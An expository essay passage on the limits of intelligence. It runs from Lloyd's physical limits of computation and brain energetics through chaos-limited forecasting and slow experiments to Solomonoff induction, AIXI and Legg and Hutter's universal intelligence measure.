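Lloyd estimated the computer's maximum memory from the greatest entropy that this much energy can have in a litre. He modelled the contents as radiation at about 600 million kelvin and got 2 × 10^31 bits. Bekenstein's formula allows far more, but most physical systems come nowhere near that maximum. Each bit in Lloyd's computer could flip about 10^19 times a second, or billions of times before light crossed the machine, so it would suit only highly parallel work.

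Lloyd's machine would also be extremely hot. Every computer makes some errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which releases heat. Lloyd calculated that even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, the machine would have to give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, through a surface the size of a small tile. He compared the state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion and saw this heat as a good reason to run the machine more slowly.

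He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus stores one bit. With about 10^25 nuclei, each flipping up to 10^15 times a second, it could perform 10^40 operations a second, ten orders of magnitude below the maximum but thirty above the laptops of the time. He then considered compressing the kilogram into a black hole. It would run at the maximum speed, and signals would cross it about as fast as its bits flipped, so it could handle tasks whose steps must be done in sequence. It would evaporate after about 10^-19 seconds and 10^32 operations. Finding out whether it could compute at all would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have.

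Lloyd did not guarantee that anyone could reach these limits. He noted that closing the gap of forty orders of magnitude would take 250 years at the rate of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, and he thought the law was highly unlikely to hold that long.

### The human brain against the same limits

The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light is three million times faster and travels 450 kilometres in the same time. A machine the size of a small country could therefore send signals between its parts in as little time as a brain does.

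The brain runs on about 20 watts, which at body temperature would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures a second. A common but very uncertain estimate is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, so its power would allow several million erasures per FLOP. The brain is even further from the limit for its size. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would perform 10^25 times as many operations a second.

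Yet biological brains may have little room to improve. *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011) argues that a larger brain can hold more neurons, but in most mammals the neurons also get larger and further apart. Their axons, the fibres that carry signals, then have to be longer, and also thicker to keep signals from arriving late. Wiring therefore takes up a growing share of the brain's volume as brains get larger. Thicker axons also use more energy. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster. The human brain already uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, though it makes up only 2% of the body's weight.

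Making neurons smaller to pack more of them into a brain also makes their signals less reliable. Neurons produce electrical pulses with ion channels, tiny protein valves that heat can open by accident. Having many channels reduces the effect of these accidents, but a thin axon has room for only a few. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become too noisy to be useful at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres, because a single channel opening by accident can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Laughlin expected diminishing returns from further growth, rather than a hard limit like the speed of light.

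This argument applies only weakly to machines, because almost every step depends on a property of neurons. A data centre can be larger than a skull and use more energy than one animal can get from food. Engineers can also start again with a new design, whereas evolution has to modify existing parts. Scientific American pointed out that chips faced a similar noise problem, because in transistors about 10 nanometres across, one stray boron atom could determine whether the transistor worked. Chip-makers largely avoided this by changing the transistor's shape so that its channel needs few or no added atoms. Wiring constrains machines too, since moving data uses much of a modern chip's energy, but it becomes a problem at a very different scale.

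Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim about speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Transistors switch billions of times a second, and they estimate that the fastest neurons pulse about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor switches in a row to do the work of one pulse, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what hardware permits. It leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, which they guess would take no more than about a thousand switches in sequence, and the time a real computer spends fetching data from memory. The physical case for much faster thought is good, but the figure of 10,000 depends on those guesses.

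### How much room is left

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (February 2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought tried to estimate from physical limits how much further effective compute could grow. They call the paper a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They leave out regulation and other human constraints, and accept that diminishing returns could slow progress long before it reaches a physical limit.

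Davidson and colleagues base their calculation for chips on Landauer's limit of 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits. They allow a little extra for intermediate steps and round up to 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips at the time managed about 10^13, so the limit was about three million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. They cite an estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI that only about two of these orders of magnitude are available within the current way of making chips.

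For chip production, they estimate that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, which leaves room for a hundredfold increase. Solar power on Earth could then multiply the energy supply by about 3,000, and capturing the Sun's whole output could multiply it by another billion. With their rounding, the totals are:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
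| Better software | about 13 | 13 |
| Chips close to Landauer's limit | about 6 | 19 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with the Sun's whole output | about 9 | 33 |

The software figure is the largest and the least certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 FLOP and that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29. If the two ended up about equally capable, the brain would be five orders of magnitude more efficient at learning. They then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, partly because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

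The note's assumed size for GPT-6 now looks too high. It was based on the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 matching the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an unofficial forum analysis, puts frontier models at only about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and 2 × 10^28 in 2028. Another forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, calculates that even training systems costing $140 billion each would allow only about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028. A run of 10^29 FLOP is more plausible around the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that chip supply could support 9 × 10^29 FLOP by then, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If a model trained with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is as capable as GPT-6 was expected to be in the note, the gap to the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the middle estimate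 for software falls to 11.

The brain is also hard to use as a benchmark. A lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 10^15 FLOP a second for about 30 years, but in a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 a second plausible. That range alone could raise or lower the software estimate by a factor of 100. The comparison also requires the model and the person to be equally capable, but a language model knows far more than any person and may still fail at things most people find easy.

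The lifetime figure also excludes the work evolution did on the brain's starting design. The estimate assumes that researchers can find an equally good design. If they can, the omission doesn't matter, because they would do the search once, not in every training run. The further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, which can't be calculated from any law of physics.

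The chip estimate has a firmer basis, but 10 erasures per FLOP is probably too few for conventional circuits. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and a conventional chip overwrites each gate's output every time the circuit runs. At 300 erasures per multiplication, the room for improvement would shrink from 6.5 orders of magnitude to about 5. Getting down to 10 would require undoing most intermediate steps instead of erasing their results, which is a partial form of reversible computing.

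Davidson and colleagues note that fully reversible computing could push the limit above 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, but they don't estimate how far. A logically reversible circuit can still waste energy through friction-like losses. Keeping those losses low generally means running slowly, so the same output would take more chips. Error correction also has to erase some information, which uses energy. Still, researchers in Landauer's field have a poor record of judging which energy losses are unavoidable, so it would be rash to treat 3 × 10^19 as final.

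Even on less generous assumptions, a lot of room remains. The low estimate for software, starting from the smaller model, is 7 orders of magnitude, and conventional circuits add about 5. Together they would multiply effective compute a trillionfold without using more energy. If chip-makers never get beyond the current paradigm, the gain would still be about a billionfold. The larger totals of 24 and 33 orders of magnitude depend on building an enormous amount of solar power, and the total of 33 also requires surrounding the Sun with collectors. These totals describe what physics seems to allow, not what to expect in the next decade.

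### From computation to capability

The brain shows that human-level capability can fit into 1.4 kilograms and run on 20 watts. Physics could keep AI below that level only if it forced machines to use energy and matter much less efficiently than brains do, and none of the limits above implies this. How far AI could exceed human capability is harder to determine, because a limit on computation restricts the number of operations, while capability also depends on what each operation achieves.

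A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10^93 bits. That is far too few to check the 10^98,992 tours of the Swedish travelling-salesman instance one by one. Researchers solved the instance with about 10^19 operations by using a much better method, which the physical limit did not rule out.

A large increase in computation can also bring only a small gain. For an algorithm that needs 2^(0.39n) steps in the worst case, as in the 3-SAT guarantee, the full 33 orders of magnitude would add only about 280 variables to the formulas it is sure to solve in a given time. Many formulas are much easier than the worst case, so the gain on those could be far larger. In chess, if the past trend of 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing power continued, the same increase would add about 8,000 points. But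 the rules of chess limit how strong a player can get, because nobody can beat an opponent who never makes a mistake, however much computation they use.

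## From 1963: limits on prediction and on the speed of experiments

Extra computation is of little use without information about the world. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered by accident in 1961 how much that information matters. To repeat part of a run of a simplified weather model, he typed in the numbers from an earlier printout. The computer kept six decimal places but the printout showed only three, so he entered 0.506 where the machine had held 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, but the gap between them doubled about every four simulated days, and during the second month they lost all resemblance.

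Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, described the same behaviour in a much simpler system of three equations for a layer of fluid heated from below. When the solutions of such equations never settle into a repeating pattern, slightly different starting states can develop into considerably different ones. Scientists now call such systems chaotic, a word Lorenz did not use in the paper. Nothing in his equations is random, and two identical starting states would have identical futures, but nobody can measure a starting state exactly. The paper's title "did not excite anybody", according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, but the paper later influenced fields from astronomy to medicine.

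### What a better measurement buys

Suppose the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useful until its error reaches some size δ. If the starting error is ε, the forecast lasts for

2 × log₂(δ/ε) days.

The accuracy a forecast needs grows exponentially with its length. Extending a forecast by ten days gives the error time to double five more times, so the starting error has to be 2⁵ = 32 times smaller. Extending it by twenty days requires a starting error 1,024 times smaller, and a measurement a million times more accurate extends the forecast by about 40 days.

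*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, applies this to superintelligence. It argues that cognition is mainly for predicting the future and planning for it, and that machines with vastly more computing power than people may be only marginally better at this. In its simplest example, an object's position changes once a second, and each new value is the square of the previous one, minus 1.9. If the starting position is off by one angstrom (10^-10 metres, about the size of an atom), a forecast holds for 49 seconds. Measuring the starting position a million times more accurately extends that to 74 seconds, only 1.5 times as long. Even reducing the error to the Planck length, about 10^-35 metres, would make the forecast last only 3.14 times as long as the original. In an example with three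 bodies attracting each other by gravity, the same improvement makes the forecast last 5.6 times as long.

The calculation is sound, but the ratios depend on the initial accuracy of measurement. In the first example, each extra decimal place adds about four seconds of prediction. Someone who could measure only to the nearest centimetre could predict roughly 16 seconds ahead, and a million times more accuracy would extend that to about 41 seconds, more than two and a half times as far.

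Doubling times also differ enormously between systems. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is why astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The paper closes by suggesting that accurate forecasts of events on the human scale may be impossible beyond minutes, hours or days. Supporting that suggestion therefore requires a doubling time for each kind of event, because knowing that a system is chaotic isn't enough to work out how fast its errors grow.

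A larger gap in the argument is that achieving a goal often doesn't require a long forecast. A person balancing a broom on one hand can't predict where it will be in a minute, but can keep it upright by watching and correcting it, which only requires predicting as far as the next correction. Sensitivity to small changes can even help, because small pushes then have large effects. NASA used this sensitivity in the 1980s to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet on very little fuel, since small changes of speed near the Earth and Moon can greatly alter a spacecraft's path.

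The paper also tests planning, using the chess engine Stockfish. In 100 mid-game positions, it compares the moves Stockfish chose after limited searches with the engine's top three moves after examining 2³⁴ positions, which took about four hours. A search of 2³⁰ positions was no more likely to find one of those three moves than a search of 2²³, which is 128 times smaller. But the reference moves came from the same engine, so the test can't reveal moves that Stockfish misjudges. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, had beaten Stockfish heavily.

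By the paper's own estimate, a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games. A system could be "only marginally better" in this sense and still win most of its contests against people.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known forecasting limit is that nobody can predict day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early simulation of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit could be absolute. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, and then spread to the large ones. Each finer level of measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first refinement added a day, the next half a day,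 the next a quarter, and so on, the total gain would never reach two days. In simple chaos, by contrast, every halving of the error extends the forecast by the same amount.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with detailed physics-based models in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019). They put the practical limit at around ten days and found that reducing the starting error tenfold would extend it by up to five days.

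Vonich and Hakim (2025) used a different test in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, based on GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for weather forecasting. They ran a forecast, compared it with a reconstruction of the real weather, calculated how each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, adjusted those numbers slightly and repeated the process. They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. The error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of those times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted up to 32 days of weather. These forecasts met the usual standard of usefulness for 27.5 days and had detectable skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in weather analyses.

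The method has to know what the weather turned out to be, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim claimed only that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month. If small-scale errors made that impossible after two weeks, no such states should exist. But the adjustments might have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the starting weather. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network, its four-day error fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

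Their later work makes that explanation more plausible. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting weather the same and adjusted GraphCast itself for each date. Changing about 90,000 numbers, 0.25% of the network's size, also cut the ten-day error by 86%. If correcting the model works as well as correcting the starting state, we can't tell from either result which was wrong, and both improvements may partly come from fitting a known answer.

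Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under that rule, changing the starting states alone reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% before, while the improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result suggests a longer limit on prediction.

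Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that neural networks forecast the weather so well because their training data leave out small, fast changes. The networks learn the average effect of those changes on large weather systems without picking up their rapid error growth. In a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, a network trained only on the slow variables forecast them with about a seventh of the error of one trained on all the variables.

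Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its versions step forward by different amounts, and the useful range fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour steps. Some of that drop may simply come from the model's own errors building up, since the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that resembles today, so it doesn't apply to other methods.

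Two weeks is still a reasonable estimate of the limit for a single forecast of midlatitude weather, though averages over many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days. Nobody has yet found a way to identify in advance the starting states that allow month-long forecasts.

### Predicting people

Researchers have no equations from which to calculate a doubling time for people's lives, so they have to measure predictability directly. The best-known attempt is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some of the answers and scored each entry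 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect.

The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple four-variable statistical model did almost as well as the most sophisticated machine-learning models.

This is good evidence that those data and methods could not predict those outcomes, but it doesn't establish a fundamental limit. The teams could train on only about 2,100 families and had six times as many variables as families, so complicated methods had little chance to show an advantage. Data on more families would help with that. The survey may also have missed what mattered most in particular families, and asking different questions would help there. Neither change would help predict events at age 12 that nothing at age nine foreshadowed.

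AI has been catching up with the best human forecasters at predicting world events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training.

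In October 2025 the institute reported difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), 0.101 for the best language model and 0.131 for GPT-4, from 2023. The best model was ahead of the general public. Extending the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

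Even if AI matched superforecasters, that would not show how much further it could improve. If an event has a 10% chance of happening given everything anyone could know today, the best possible forecast is 10%. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and more intelligence can't improve on that. If superforecasters are already near such a floor on most questions, AI can beat them only by a small margin, though it could still answer far more questions. Nobody knows where the floor is. If several generations of stronger models stopped at about the same score, that would be some evidence of a floor.

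### When the predictor is part of what it predicts

People, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. In the extreme case, a machine has to announce whether a lamp will be on in a minute, and someone has wired the lamp to do the opposite of what the machine announces. Every announcement is wrong, however much information the machine has. This is Turing's argument about the halting problem with a lamp in place of a program. A second machine that didn't announce its prediction could be right every time.

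Most reactions to a forecast are less contrary than the lamp's. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if voters respond to it, as long as a small change in the forecast changes the vote only slightly. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a poll, and each percentage point in the published forecast lowers her share by 0.2 points because some supporters stay at home. A forecast of 50% then lowers her share by 10 points and comes true. The lamp has no such forecast because it jumps from one state to the other. In other cases, more than one forecast would come true. If people trust the forecaster, predicting a bank run can start one and predicting calm can prevent one, so the forecaster partly decides what happens.

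A system also has difficulty predicting its own decisions. If it needs an hour of computation to reach a decision, simulating itself exactly generally won't give the answer any sooner. Opponents can limit prediction further by acting randomly. In rock-paper-scissors, even a superintelligence can't, on average, beat a player who chooses at random unless it can see that player's choice.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines self-reference with chaos. If errors grow exponentially at rate λ, a forecast with starting error ε stays within tolerance δ for a time

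T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε),

where C is a constant. Ganguly argues that an AI agent can't always work out its own maximum T. It would have to check that its forecasts stay within the tolerance for every possible starting state and at every moment up to T. A procedure that could do this for every chaotic system would, on his account, have to solve a version of the halting problem. If the agent's model of the world includes the agent, it also has to verify its own reasoning, which brings in Gödel's second theorem.

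Ganguly gives only a sketch of a proof. A full proof would, like Turing's theorem, rule out only a method that works for every system. Weather services estimate how far ahead they can predict by comparing thousands of old forecasts with what happened. An AI agent could do the same and learn roughly how far ahead it can predict, without proving anything about itself.

### Experiments that take time

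Getting more information about the world usually means waiting for it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, discusses this limit. He proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", much as economists ask how much extra output one more worker or machine would bring. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a very intelligent system may similarly gain little from more intelligence if it lacks something else, such as information it has to wait for.

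Amodei named five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed. Some fields lack data, and he gave particle physics as an example. Some systems are chaotic or otherwise too complex to predict. Laws and habits slow people down, and the laws of physics can't be changed. He nonetheless expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a roughly tenfold acceleration that he estimated by judgement rather than from a model. He thought the five factors would badly hold up intelligence at first, but that it would gradually find ways around most of them.

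Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, does offer a model. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, imagines an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next from a pool in which a fraction r would pay off. With probability β the agent picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. The chance that its next test succeeds is

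β + (1 − β)r.

A more intelligent agent has a higher β, and its speed-up over a less intelligent one is the ratio of their chances. If β is 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, and 5% of hypotheses are good, the ratio is 0.905/0.145, or about 6. As good hypotheses become rarer, the ratio rises towards 0.9/0.1 = 9 without reaching it.

The cap exists because nobody can succeed in more than 100% of tests, so an agent that already succeeds in one test out of ten can be beaten by at most a factor of ten. The cap is therefore low only if today's scientists already choose their tests well. If they succeed once in a thousand tests, better choices could make discovery up to a thousand times faster. Luuk doesn't measure β for real scientists, and his cap is close to Amodei's tenfold figure because he uses 0.1 as an example.

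He also simulated the search. The agents explored 100 real hypotheses, some testable only after others had been confirmed, mixed in most scenarios with 900 worthless ones. When each test took 100 units of time, the agent with β = 0.1 needed 8,753 units on average to make every discovery open to it, and the agent with β = 0.9 needed 979. A perfect chooser still needed 902, because it had to make about nine discoveries at 100 units each. When each test took one unit, it needed 9.4. Compulsory approvals also reduced the advantage of intelligence. With these fast tests, the agent with β = 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as the one with β = 0.1, but only 2.8 times as fast when approvals made ten important steps take twenty times longer.

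The formula assumes that the pool of hypotheses is fixed and r never changes. In a real search, a good chooser uses up the promising hypotheses early, while a poor one improves its odds as it eliminates bad ones. The speed-up therefore depends on when it is measured. Luuk points out that both agents would finish at the same time if they had to test every hypothesis, but the better chooser's lead would look larger at an early milestone. The simulation lets the pool change, and confirmed discoveries make further hypotheses testable. But every hypothesis is on the list from the start, so the simulation doesn't cover a scientist thinking of one that nobody had considered.

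The minimum of nine tests also assumes that each test examines one hypothesis, that tests happen one after another and that intelligence can't shorten them. Ronald Fisher showed in the 1920s how a single agricultural experiment could vary several factors at once and measure all their effects. A laboratory can also run many trials in parallel. If it could test a thousand candidates at the same time, the first success would take one round and skill in choosing would hardly matter. The total time would then depend on the longest chain of experiments in which each needs the result of the one before.

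Luuk replies that parallel trials produce more results but don't make any single result arrive sooner. That is true for a drug whose benefit takes five years to appear, though researchers can sometimes avoid the wait by measuring something that changes earlier. In HIV trials, the amount of virus in the blood was a good predictor of whether a treatment worked. But researchers also need to check that the earlier change predicts the benefit. In the 1980s doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming that this would prevent deaths, until a large trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

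Better instruments can shorten the tests. An international project took 13 years to sequence the first human genome, and a laboratory can now sequence one in under a day. Luuk argues that a new method must go through slow testing of its own before anyone can rely on it, but he accepts that later experiments could then be much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. An instrument has to be developed only once to save time on every later test.

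Simulation can replace some experiments. Determining the structure of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years, while DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts many structures in minutes. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that people had determined through slow experiments over five decades. Where no such data exist, someone has to collect them or know the underlying physics well enough to calculate the answer.

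Luuk calls purely digital work an exception to his argument about slow experiments. In mathematics and much of software, a computer can check a candidate in seconds or minutes. His cap on the ratio still applies there, but even a modest speed-up can mean very fast progress when tests are this quick.

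## 1964 to 2007: a mathematical definition of maximal intelligence

The perfect chooser in Luuk's simulation worked from a fixed list of hypotheses. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor whose list contains every hypothesis a computer program can express. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg later built on his work to define the most intelligent agent possible. Their definition gives mathematical form to the highest of Ord's ceilings, the limits of intelligence itself.

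### Solomonoff's predictor

Any set of observations fits many hypotheses. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people expect 10 next, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer the simpler rule, in line with Occam's razor, and Solomonoff made that preference exact.

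The complexity K of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its predictions on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Researchers now call this Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a trillion random digits have very high complexity because no program that prints them is much shorter than the digits.

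Before any data arrive, each hypothesis gets a weight of 2^−K, so every extra bit of length halves the weight. No hypothesis on the list gets a weight of zero, so enough evidence can give any of them the largest weight. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

Suppose one hypothesis, which takes 10 bits, is that a string of binary digits is random, and another, which takes 20 bits, specifies every digit. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576, so the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of the shorter one. By Bayes' rule, new data multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assigned to those data. Each digit that the longer hypothesis predicts correctly doubles the odds in its favour, because the shorter one assigned that digit a probability of one half. After 10 correct digits the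 odds are even, and after 20 they are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the longer hypothesis, though a single wrong digit would eliminate it.

Weaker evidence takes longer to overturn the same preference. Suppose the 10-bit hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the 20-bit hypothesis is that it lands heads 60% of the time. If the 20-bit hypothesis is true, it typically takes about 340 tosses to become as probable as the 10-bit one.

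Solomonoff's predictor never picks a winner. It averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, using their current weights. Solomonoff first bounded its total error 14 years after his original work, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. For a world without randomness, take the probability that the predictor gives to wrong outcomes at each step, and add these up over all time. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the limit on the total as

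K ln 2,

where K is the complexity of the world. For a world describable in 1,000 bits, that is 693.

If the predictor has to name one binary digit at a time, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes in such a world, however long it runs. The weights of all the hypotheses add up to at most 1 at the start. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the predictor names a digit only if at least half the weight favours it. The true hypothesis keeps its weight of 2^−1000 throughout. After 1,000 mistakes, at most 2^−1000 of the total weight can remain, so only the true hypothesis is left and the predictor makes no more mistakes.

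A thousand bits is only 125 characters of text, and nobody knows the complexity of the real world. The bound also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. A rule that changes after a trillion steps takes only a few more bits to write down than one that never changes, and the predictor may well be wrong at that step.

In a world with randomness, a similar bound applies to the gap between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. For a fair coin, the predictor settles on 50% and can do no better. It therefore has the same minimum error as any other forecaster when today's information doesn't determine an event.

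### From prediction to action

In 2000 Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that uses Solomonoff's method of prediction to decide what to do. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The rewards define the agent's goal. In chess, for example, the reward could be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so its hypotheses are all the computable environments, including their rules for giving rewards. Simpler ones get more weight, as before. At each turn it updates the weights, uses them to calculate how much reward every possible course of action would bring on average, and takes the first action of the best one.

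AIXI has no separate rule for when to explore. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.6 every turn, while an untried lever has a 25% chance of being one that gives 1 every turn and a 75% chance of being one that always gives nothing. With one turn left, the untried lever would give 0.25 on average, so AIXI pulls the familiar one. With ten turns left, the familiar lever would give 6 in total. Trying the other lever once and then keeping whichever is better would give 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 9 × 0.6 = 6.55 on average, so AIXI tries it.

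Seven years later, Legg and Hutter turned this into a measure that applies to any agent. They reviewed definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) (upsilon) is its score.
- E is the set of all computable environments that never pay more than 1 in total.
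- μ is one of those environments, and K(μ) is its complexity in bits.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent earns in that environment on average.

The score depends on how well an agent does across many environments. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low because it gets high reward in one environment with a small weight and almost none elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

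### A maximum that no program can reach

No agent can score above 1, because V is never more than 1 and the weights never add up to more than 1. AIXI gets the highest score that any agent can, because the score is the average reward under the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. Legg and Hutter attribute this to having derived the score from earlier work on AIXI.

Even AIXI scores less than 1. One environment might give a reward of 1 for moving left first and 0 for moving right, while another does the reverse. Every agent has to make its first move before it knows which environment it is in, so no agent can get the maximum reward in both.

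No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. If a program prints the data, K is at most that program's length. But shorter programs may still be running, and because of the halting problem there is no general way to tell whether one of them will eventually print the same data.

A trick like the contrary lamp shows that this problem extends beyond one formula. For any program that predicts binary digits, someone can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is then wrong at every step, in a world hardly more complex than itself. So no program can match Solomonoff's bound in every computable world. In 2006 Legg also showed that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. So no short program can learn everything, though a longer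 program may always learn more.

Planning is a separate difficulty. With four possible actions and ten possible responses at each turn, looking 20 turns ahead means comparing about 10^32 futures, even for a single known environment.

Programs can still approach AIXI. Genewein and colleagues write that known methods are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. They also suggest that training a large network to predict internet text is a resource-limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor. Researchers are still working out how good such approximations can be. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) evaluates learned predictors by the total squared error that Solomonoff used in 1978.

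The score is just as hard to compute. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes it as "only asymptotically computable", meaning a calculation can keep getting closer to the true score, but we can never know whether it is close. A practical test can estimate the score by generating programs at random, using each as an environment and averaging the agent's results.

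### Best on average, and the no-free-lunch theorems

AIXI is optimal in that no agent earns more reward on average under the prior weights, but a worse reasoner can do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. In the first twelve rounds, a player who says "Yes" gets the note. An intelligent player says "Yes" again in the 13th, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who does. A player too dull to have noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the more intelligent answer, because it was the better choice given what the player knew.

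AIXI has unlimited computation but starts without data, so it would still have to wait for the result of a slow experiment.

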